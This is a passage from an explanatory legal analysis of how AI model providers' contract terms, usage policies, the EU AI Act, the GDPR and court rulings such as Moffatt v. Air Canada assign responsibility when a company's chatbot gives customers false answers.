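OpenAI's Service terms extend its indemnity for API customers to third-party claims that output infringes intellectual property rights. In an announcement that Durner quotes in *Anthropic Indemnification*, Anthropic promised that from January 2024 it would defend API customers against copyright claims over their authorized use of its services or outputs, and pay the resulting judgments and approved settlements. According to ConductAtlas' summary of Anthropic's 2025 Commercial Terms, Anthropic and its customers each indemnify the other for intellectual property claims.

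OpenAI gives no matching indemnity for claims that an answer was false, so it would not cover the software firm if the insurer's customer sued the firm over the physiotherapy bill. Its agreement instead requires the firm, as OpenAI's customer, to defend OpenAI and cover damages and legal fees when a third party's claim relates to the firm's application or content. If the insurer's customer sued OpenAI, the firm would have to pay for OpenAI's defense. The twelve-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe far more than it had ever paid for the model.

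The older Business Terms were slightly more favorable to builders. They required the customer to cover claims related to its input, whereas the 2025 agreement refers to customer content. If that term still includes output, the builder now has to cover claims related to the model's output as well as the builder's input.

OpenAI's copyright indemnity excludes output that someone has modified or combined with other companies' products. Nearly every application builder combines the model with its own software, and the insurer's assistant also adds policy documents, so OpenAI could dispute the indemnity even in a copyright case. The indemnity also doesn't apply if the customer disabled or didn't use relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. Builders therefore have a reason to switch those features on, but doing so doesn't protect them against a claim that an answer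 was false.

Providers have a plausible reason to treat the two kinds of claim differently. A model that reproduces a protected text usually learned it in training, and the provider chose the training data. A false answer might come from training, but it could just as easily come from the builder's search or the insurer's old file. This would justify refusing to cover an answer based on an outdated clause, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to cover a fact the model invented after receiving the right document.

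### Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses

A disclaimer tells the builder who bears the risk. Anthropic's usage policy goes further and requires particular precautions, and it has changed several times.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the content before consumers received it, and to disclose that they used Anthropic's services. The policy also stated that the business was responsible for the information's "accuracy and appropriateness."

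Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) kept that sentence and lengthened the list of uses, adding insurance, including coverage decisions by health insurers. Anthropic required review of advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals, and "strongly encouraged" it for other content.

Anthropic's August 2025 *Usage policy update* limited its requirements for high-risk uses to outputs that consumers see, excluding business-to-business uses. The clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* still called for a qualified professional to review advice and decisions before anyone received or finalized them.

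The current policy does not include that limit. Its requirements now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a recommendation in one of eleven areas, if an individual might rely on it as advice or if it leads to a decision about an individual. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants for an employer could have argued under the 2025 wording that only another business saw the ranking. The 2026 list includes the ranking of candidates, and the requirements apply even if the applicant never sees the output.

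Anthropic presents most of the 2026 changes to its usage policy as clarifications. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the company regards the high-risk duties as unchanged, but warns product teams that a customer or the teams' own lawyers can now hold them to whatever the policy states explicitly.

The sentence about accuracy has changed too. In 2023 and 2024 it made the business responsible, but now the "qualified person" who reviews a recommendation "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what is delivered or decided. This person needs training or experience in the field, a license where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. Naming an individual may discourage a company from treating review as a formality, but it also makes it less clear which company has to provide the reviewer. Anthropic requires "users"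 to put the controls in place, and its definition of "users" includes both businesses that use the API and the end users of their products. The software firm and the insurer could each read this as the other's duty.

The new list of high-risk uses leaves out automatically generated content for publication. The previous policy treated such content as high-risk and required human review and disclosure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A builder's product no longer falls under the review requirement just because it publishes news articles without an editor, even though a false article can reach many more people than a false chat reply.

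Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids all customers to create or spread "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues." Its literal wording could cover a chatbot that gets a drug's side effects wrong by accident. The ban's heading refers to disinformation, which usually means deliberate deception, whereas the 2024 heading used "misinformation." An honest mistake therefore seems less likely to count as a breach now, though the ban's wording could still cover one.

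### Does a question about coverage need human review?

The insurance category covers "making a coverage, prior-authorization, or medical-necessity determination." Whether the assistant does this depends on the wording of its reply and how much information it has about the customer. Anthropic excludes general information that doesn't apply to an individual's circumstances, and fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual. It also waives the human review requirement, where the law permits, for certain decisions that wholly favor the individual.

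The table applies those rules to replies the assistant might give. The classifications are interpretations of the policy, because Anthropic gives no example of an insurance chatbot.

| Reply | Likely category | Review before the customer sees it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The standard plan covers ten sessions a year after a doctor's referral." | General information | No |
| "Your plan covers physiotherapy, but you need a referral first." | Coverage determination with a condition | Probably |
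| "We will not pay for the sessions you had in March." | Outcome of a claim | Yes |
| "Your doctor ordered physiotherapy, and we approve all ten sessions." | Wholly favorable approval of care a clinician ordered | No |
| An approved sentence, filled in from a database of plan terms | Fixed rule | No |

The false answer in the insurer's case is hard to classify. "The policy covers ten sessions a year" could be general information, which nobody has to review. But the customer asked about "my policy" and would reasonably take the reply as applying to them. If the reply is a determination, it needs review even though it looks favorable, because the exception for approving coverage only applies to care that a clinician has ordered, and this customer had no referral. The correct answer would not qualify for the exception either, because Anthropic does not count approval with conditions as wholly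 favorable.

Requiring an employee to approve every reply would remove most of the benefit of an instant assistant. A builder therefore has a reason to keep replies general or to use the database lookup described earlier. Only the lookup makes the answers more accurate. If the assistant describes last year's terms in general language, the reply avoids the review requirement but is still wrong. The builder then has only the general duty to evaluate outputs.

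The disclosure rule is simpler. Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to tell users that they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface, whether or not the use is high-risk. The software firm can add the disclosure, but the insurer controls the page and could remove it.

OpenAI's Service terms contain similar but narrower rules. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions, which would matter if the assistant began advising the customer whether to have physiotherapy. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for medical organizations, must always verify the information it provides and use independent professional judgment about patients. OpenAI tells users of its financial products to review important information before relying on it. None of these clauses clearly applies to a question about what an insurance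 policy covers.

### What a provider can see and enforce

Anthropic has broadened its power to restrict or end a customer's access. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy let the company act if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only suspicion. Anthropic also added a warning to the list of possible responses, so a builder need not lose access over a first offense. OpenAI can suspend a customer for violating its agreement or policies. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and to restore access promptly once it has verified that the customer fixed the problem.

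Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers to state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It gives no example of a builder that lost access because nobody reviewed its chatbot's answers.

A skipped check is also harder for the provider to detect. OpenAI's agreement allows it to use the content of requests and replies to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It could find an instruction to abstain when the passages hold no answer, or notice that a product gives medical advice. But any quotation search, database comparison or human approval happens after the model replies and need not involve the provider, so the provider may be unable to tell whether it took place. If the builder tests claims with a second model from the same provider, the provider may see those requests, but it won't see them if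 the second model comes from a competitor.

Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through a reseller, in a copy from July 2025, require them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance and use of the services. Anthropic could also use these terms to ask who reviews the software firm's replies and what qualifications the reviewers have. But it would first need a reason to ask, and its usage policy doesn't require builders to keep or submit records of their reviews.

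Anthropic also asks customers to report outputs that may be inaccurate. This would help most with errors that come from the model itself, since reports from many builders could reveal a pattern that no single builder would notice. Reporting the outdated physiotherapy clause would not help, because that error did not come from the model.

### Models that builders download

A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this oversight, because it sees no requests and has no account to suspend. It can set license conditions and state the model's intended uses, but it depends on builders to follow them.

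OpenAI's terms for software that customers install on their own systems include the usual restrictions and disclaimers, and require the customer to delete every copy when the license ends. OpenAI can cut off access to its API itself, but with installed software it must either trust the customer to delete the files or go to court.

Google ran into this limit in late 2025, when it withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, one of its own services, after the model produced false claims about a senator. The withdrawal stopped people from using Gemma through AI Studio, but it did not correct or delete copies that people had already downloaded. If the insurer's assistant had run on such a copy, it would have kept working, and the software firm would have had to decide for itself whether the episode called for new tests.

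### Why the terms put accuracy on the builder

The main argument for these terms is that a provider can't know what each answer is for. Anthropic and OpenAI both tie the duty to evaluate output to the customer's "use case." A sentence about physiotherapy that is harmless in a short story might be expensive on an insurer's website. The terms also place the duty close to the people who can fix errors caused by old documents or failed searches.

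Builders can object that they are held responsible for a model they cannot inspect. The software firm can't find out why the model drops a condition from one clause and keeps it in another, and neither company's accuracy clause requires the provider to share what it knows about the model's weaknesses. The objection is strongest for a small firm that rents a model through an API and weakest for a large one that can test several models and negotiate its own terms. It is also weak when the firm's own search or instructions caused the error.

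A builder can still promise its customers more than the provider promises the builder. Loyal Agents, which compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, makes this point about firms that build AI agents on other companies' models. The software firm could, for example, guarantee the insurer that no reply will omit a referral requirement. OpenAI's terms give the firm no matching guarantee, so it would need to price the risk or insure against it.

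## What do EU rules require of each party before anything goes wrong?

The software firm and its model provider can agree on which of them bears a loss, but their contract can't remove duties that EU law imposes. Most of those duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the strictest duties, so much of what follows does not bind anyone yet.

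| Date | What applies | Whom it affects in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models (Articles 53 and 55) | Model provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules (Article 50); power to fine model providers | Software firm, insurer; model provider |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for systems already on the market before August 2026 | Software firm |
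| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period for models released before August 2025 | Model provider |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, including health insurance pricing (Articles 15 and 25) | All three, if the assistant sets prices |

Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant rules apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. A pricing tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the accuracy duties for years.

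### Which company is the "provider"?

The AI Act uses "provider" for both the company behind a model and the company behind a finished AI system, here called the system provider. The system provider is usually the application builder, but the definition also includes a company that has someone else develop a system and puts it into service under its own name.

If the software firm sells the insurer a ready-made assistant under the firm's brand, the firm is the system provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the insurer commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, the insurer may be the system provider, even though it wrote no code, and would then take on most of the builder's duties. The examples below assume the firm sells the assistant under its own brand.

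### What the model provider must tell the builder

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to draw up documentation for builders, keep it up to date and make it available. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 101* says builders need this understanding to integrate models into their products.

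The documentation must also contain certain minimum information, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out in eleven items.

| Annex XII item | What it would tell the software firm |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Whether the model is meant for customer service |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Which uses need precautions, such as human review |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and how to get it |
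| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware or software | How it can work with a document search |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Which software versions to install |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | The model's design and size |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether it accepts scanned policy documents |
| 1(h) License | What the firm may do with the model |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration | Instructions for use and required tools |
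| 2(b) Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | How many retrieved passages fit in one request |
| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation | Where the data came from and how the provider selected it |

No item requires a hallucination rate, an accuracy score or any other test result. Item 2(c) comes closest, but it concerns the data the provider used for testing, which a provider can describe fully without disclosing how the model performed on it. Article 53(1)(a) does require evaluation results, but in a separate set of documents that the provider keeps for regulators. The EU's AI Office can request those results, but the software firm has no express right to them.

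The firm can still argue that the general requirement goes further than the list. In the tests described earlier, some models invented answers far more often than others when the documents contained no answer. A builder that knows a model's parameter count but not how often it invents answers hardly has a good understanding of its limitations. The provider could answer that legislators chose the minimum items and left accuracy out, that a warning about false statements already describes the limitation, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets. The firm's argument is stronger if its own product is subject to an accuracy duty, because the documentation must then help it comply.

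### The Code of Practice and open models

Model providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code completed in July 2025, to show that they meet Article 53. A provider that does not follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each entry as information for the AI Office, national authorities or builders. The entries include architecture, licenses, intended uses, training data and energy consumption. Like Annex XII, the form has no entry for a hallucination rate.

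The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to publish contact details for requests from builders. Under the final version, a builder can also request further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the signatory should normally answer within 14 days. The software firm would do better to ask how often the model answers when the retrieved passages are insufficient than to ask whether it is "accurate," because the provider can answer the broader question vaguely.

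Article 53(2) exempts providers of many open models from the documentation duties. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a license that lets people use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the category for the most powerful models.

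A builder that downloads an exempt model may therefore receive no documentation on its limitations. The builder can partly make up for this by running as many tests as it likes on a fixed copy, but a small firm may not know which tests to run.

### Do the systemic-risk duties cover false answers?

Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks.

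A systemic risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. An insurance assistant's promise of ten sessions, made instead of explaining the referral rule, is far from meeting that definition. The Code of Practice requires every signatory with one of the most advanced models to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

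The code does, however, list a tendency to hallucinate among the model traits that can contribute to systemic risk. If a widely used model gave the same wrong drug dose in thousands of medical products, its provider might have to treat the error as a risk to public health. Even then, the provider would only have to reduce the large-scale danger, a much narrower task than making each answer true.

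### When a builder becomes a model provider

A builder that modifies a model can take on the model provider's duties. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the main test in the Commission's guidance of 18 July 2025 is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If it did, the builder becomes the provider of the modified model. If the builder can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model.

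Ordinary builders will rarely reach this limit. Suppose that the original model took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the limit is 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The software firm trains it further on 50 million tokens (word fragments) of policy documents and customer chats. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters, that gives

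6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations,

or about one part in 67,000 of the limit. Writing instructions or adding a document search involves no training at all and counts for nothing under this test.

The test is easy to apply but a poor guide to factual reliability. A builder could make a model guess more often, as the short training run on Mistral 7B did, without becoming its provider. The original provider's documentation would then no longer match the behavior of the model customers use, and Article 53 would not require anyone to document the change. A builder that does cross the limit has to document only its modification.

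### If the assistant only explains coverage

Annex III of the AI Act lists the areas in which a system can be high-risk. PensionsEurope (2026) points out in a response to the Commission that the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that tells existing customers what their policies cover does neither, so it is probably not high-risk. A public health insurer has more reason to be careful, because a separate entry covers systems that evaluate, for public authorities, whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare.

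For a private insurer's assistant, the Act's remaining duties have little to do with whether the answers are true. Article 50 requires the software firm to design the assistant so that customers learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The firm must also mark generated text in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. Under the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both the firm and the insurer must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

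Deployers also have disclosure duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report (高, 2026), mentions the duty to label AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The label isn't needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives publishers a reason to have someone review AI-written articles before publication, but it doesn't help the insurer's customer, because a private chat reply is not a publication of that kind.

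None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, so the 424 wrong answers in the earlier calculation would not by themselves breach the AI Act.

### If the assistant also prices health policies

If the firm adds a function that quotes a premium based on a person's age and medical history, that function falls within the insurance entry. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, but never if they profile individuals, and using someone's health history to set a premium almost certainly involves profiling.

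| Matter | Coverage questions only | Coverage questions and pricing, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling customers that they are talking to AI | Software firm designs this into the product | Same |
| Accuracy | No requirement in the AI Act | Software firm must achieve an appropriate level and declare it |
| Risk management and technical documentation | Not required | Software firm |
| Human oversight | Not required | Firm makes it possible; insurer assigns competent people |
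| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Not required | Insurer, before first use |
| Agreement with the model provider | Whatever the two companies choose | Must specify the information and help the firm needs to comply |

It is unclear whether the coverage answers fall under the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), published on 19 May 2026 (Lehtmets, 2026), contain a section on life and health insurance. According to the law firm William Fry, a pricing system remains high-risk under the draft even if it also helps detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose. By the same reasoning, an assistant that explains coverage and sets prices in one product would be high-risk as a whole. The company offering it could probably keep the coverage assistant out of the category by building two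 separate systems, and that design choice could lower the legal standard for coverage answers.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life, but it gives no number. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says the provider must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. Until accepted ones exist, the provider largely chooses how to measure its own product.

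The choice matters for an assistant with two functions. The firm might report how closely its premiums match later claims, and do well, while the assistant keeps omitting the referral requirement. The firm would have to test and report coverage answers separately to tell the insurer anything useful about them.

If a deployer such as the insurer controls the data going into a high-risk system, it must ensure that the data is relevant to the system's purpose. Last year's policy document arguably fails this test, so if the assistant also set prices, leaving it in place could breach the AI Act as well as the insurer's contract with the firm.

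### If the insurer changes the assistant's purpose

The insurer might itself add pricing, for example by rewriting the assistant's instructions. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system provider. The insurer would then take over the provider's obligations, including the accuracy duty.

The software firm would still have to help. The European Commission's *Article 25* includes a list, added by the Omnibus, that requires the original system provider, where relevant, to hand over sufficient technical documentation, give targeted access for testing, and inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes." The last of these is the Act's clearest requirement to disclose how a product goes wrong.

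The rule has two large gaps, however. First, the firm has no obligations under the rule if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which takes one sentence in the contract. Second, the rule covers the company that supplied the original AI system but not a company that supplied only the underlying model, so the insurer can't use it to ask the model provider why the model drops conditions.

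### What the firm and the model provider must put in writing

Another part of Article 25 does apply to the model provider. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies, so models are now clearly included. It also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

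An agreement that only makes the builder responsible for checking outputs would be hard to reconcile with this rule, because the builder can still need to know how the model behaves. But the Act doesn't list the information the agreement must cover.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that for Article 15 a supplier could report average performance, how much it varies between uses, what may cause it to deteriorate, and how the supplier measured it. The supplier could also announce updates unprompted, because a builder can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Schnurr accepts that the builder can in principle test the finished system by itself, but argues that information about the components helps it find the causes of poor performance. For instance, if the software firm had known that a new model version guesses more often, it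 could have tested unanswerable questions first.

Schnurr also identifies problems that the wording leaves open:

- The firm may rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the company that trained it. Schnurr would let information pass down the existing chain of contracts, but Article 25 is largely silent on what suppliers owe one another further up.
- A model provider may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests confidentiality agreements or, for the most sensitive material, a trusted third party.
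- Builders could send suppliers a flood of broad requests. Schnurr would require each request to relate to a specific duty under the Act.
- The model provider may hold logs that the builder needs to investigate an error but can't access through the API.

Article 25 doesn't expressly let a model provider that supplies a high-risk system avoid its duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms, although it does allow this for the original provider of a system whose purpose someone else changes. Schnurr recommends allowing it for suppliers too, unless they knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to every digital service those systems use.

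This worry is sensible for a search engine that an AI agent consults once, but less convincing for a model that writes every answer, because the builder can't get the missing information elsewhere. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although he alone is responsible for its content. A model provider that publishes safeguards for insurance uses, as Anthropic does, might find it hard to argue that it never accepted those uses.

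Providers of open models may be exempt from Article 53, but the open-source exception in Article 25 expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. A firm that builds a pricing tool on downloaded weights therefore seems to need a written agreement with a company that may not know the firm exists. Schnurr's proposal to limit the duty to companies with a direct contract would remove that requirement, but it would also leave the firm without the information the agreement would have provided.

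### False statements about people

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses accuracy more directly, requiring personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The responsible organization must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The rule applies to any AI system, high-risk or not, but covers only information about identifiable living people.

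Whether the GDPR covers a mistake can depend on how the assistant phrases it. "Your plan covers ten sessions," sent to a logged-in customer, is probably personal data because it describes that customer's entitlement, whereas "The standard plan covers ten sessions" isn't.

The accuracy duty falls on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. A model provider that trains on web pages mentioning people is normally the controller for that training. When the assistant answers a customer, the insurer is normally the controller, and the software firm and the model provider are processors, handling the data on the insurer's behalf. If the model provider keeps the conversation for its own purposes, it becomes the controller for that use. With ChatGPT, OpenAI has no business customer in the insurer's position, so it is the controller for both the training and the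 answers.

Under this division, if the model invents a fact about one of the insurer's customers, the insurer has to correct the error even though it can't change the model. It can correct its own records and block the reply, which may count as taking reasonable steps.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the accuracy principle. In April 2024 it complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. According to its case page, noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop producing inaccurate results. Norway's regulator passed the lead role to the Irish Data Protection Commission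 in 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

The Austrian complaint has not produced a published ruling on accuracy either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found only one final decision by a European regulator about ChatGPT's launch period, Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which a Rome court annulled on 18 March 2026. The violations the article lists concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, so upholding the fine would have done little to settle how accurate a chatbot must be. The article suggests that OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary may have slowed other national cases, because EU rules send continuing cases to the regulator in the company's main EU country.

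In May 2024, the ChatGPT task force of Europe's data protection authorities gave what it called a preliminary view that warning users about unreliable answers was helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. If regulators adopt this position, a disclaimer would not protect OpenAI in a case like Holmen's. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable step when a developer can't simply find a false sentence in its model and edit it.

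### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office supervises model providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) writes that the Commission sent requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

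In response to AI agents breaking into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The procedure for fines was still incomplete in October. Under draft rules, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

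None of these reported actions concerns ordinary false answers or the quality of the documentation that builders receive, so the meaning of "capabilities and limitations" remains untested. Their focus elsewhere is understandable in the months after AI agents broke into companies' systems.

高 reports that the Commission has opened a complaint channel for builders who believe a model provider has failed in its duties on technical documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. If the software firm asked its provider how often the model answers without evidence and got no useful reply, it could complain there. A small firm may hesitate, though, to report the company whose model its product depends on.

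The AI Office would not supervise the insurer's assistant itself. Under the Omnibus, it oversees most systems whose provider also made the model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise the rest. For a product made by several companies, one regulator may therefore hold the model's test results while another investigates the false answers. Many countries were also late in setting up their authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, which were due in August 2025.

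### Is there a general duty to be truthful?

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR imposes a general duty of truthfulness on model providers. The GDPR's accuracy principle comes closest, since it can apply whenever a provider's own chatbot makes a statement about a living person. It would not apply if the chatbot gave a false boiling point or misdescribed a public law.

If the AI Office decided that "limitations" in Article 53 include measured hallucination rates, providers would also have to disclose those rates to builders. A provider with a very high rate could still comply by reporting it accurately.

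Consumer law covers a wider range of subjects but is aimed at commercial conduct. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions about a product. A model provider that advertised a false error rate to consumers could break this rule. The software firm couldn't rely on the rule in the same way, because it buys the model as a business.

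Insurance law is stricter. The Insurance Distribution Directive requires the information insurers give customers about their insurance to be fair, clear and not misleading, with no exception for text written by software. In the physiotherapy case, the clearest EU duty to give a correct answer therefore falls on the insurer, which neither trained the model nor built the assistant.

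## Who is liable when a company's chatbot misinforms a customer?

Courts have also placed responsibility first on the company whose website displays the answer. The two best-known rulings on customer-service chatbots come from Canada and Germany. In each, a company in roughly the insurer's position unsuccessfully argued that it should not be held responsible for what its chatbot told people.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot described

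Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, its discounts for people traveling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued." The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount once the trip was over.

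Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, and the dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

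Moffatt had not named a legal basis for his claim. The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The claimant has to prove five things. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the physiotherapy case, assuming the same law governed it.

| What the customer must prove | Air Canada | The insurer |
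|---|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | Yes, because it was selling a service to a consumer | Very likely, for the same reason |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Yes, it contradicted the airline's policy | Yes, since January |
| The company was negligent in making it | Yes, it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Probably, because it never sent the builder the new terms |
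| The customer reasonably relied on it | Yes, Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another | Probably, unless the customer knew about the referral rule |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Yes, Moffatt paid full fare | Yes, if a correct answer would have led the customer to get a referral or skip the sessions |

The tribunal explained its finding of negligence only briefly. It noted that Air Canada had not shown why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. That is a good reason to find Moffatt's reliance reasonable, but it does little to establish what a careful airline would have done. The tribunal mentioned no evidence of how Air Canada tested or monitored the chatbot. The case would have been harder to decide if the airline had produced thorough test records.

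The tribunal based the damages on a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way, which an Air Canada agent had quoted to Moffatt by phone, because the airline offered no other figure. At that fare, the two flights would have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges. The tribunal put the amount Moffatt had paid at C$1,630.36 and awarded the difference, C$650.88. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, so the award seems to be ten dollars too low.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

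This method gave Moffatt roughly the price the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect. The tribunal's stated aim was slightly different. It wanted to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false answer, and it accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare. Taken literally, that aim would have required putting a value on a trip that would not have happened.

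The well-known ruling is a weak precedent. Such small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and National Magazine, published by the Canadian Bar Association, doubted that small claims courts would set the rules on AI and corporate liability. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, its standard contract with passengers, but did not give the tribunal a copy of those terms.

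Air Canada also did not explain what kind of chatbot it was using. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have followed a human-written script. If so, the mistake was more like an error on a web page than like a hallucination. The decision does not identify who built the chatbot, and Moffatt made no claim against a supplier.

### The specialist titles that a clinic's chatbot invented

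The German case is closer to the insurer's, because an outside firm built the chatbot and the false answers look like hallucinations. Aesthetify, based in Recklinghausen, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick."

On 3 April 2025, someone asked its chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments." Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist in Germany.

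Aesthetify said an IT firm had developed, configured and trained its chatbot using only the text of Aesthetify's website and its answers to common questions. The other side did not accept this account, but nobody disputed that those texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked or had worked at the company. The model may have attributed those titles to the directors, although the court did not try to find the cause. Checking the finished reply against the source texts might have caught the error, because nothing in them supported the claim.

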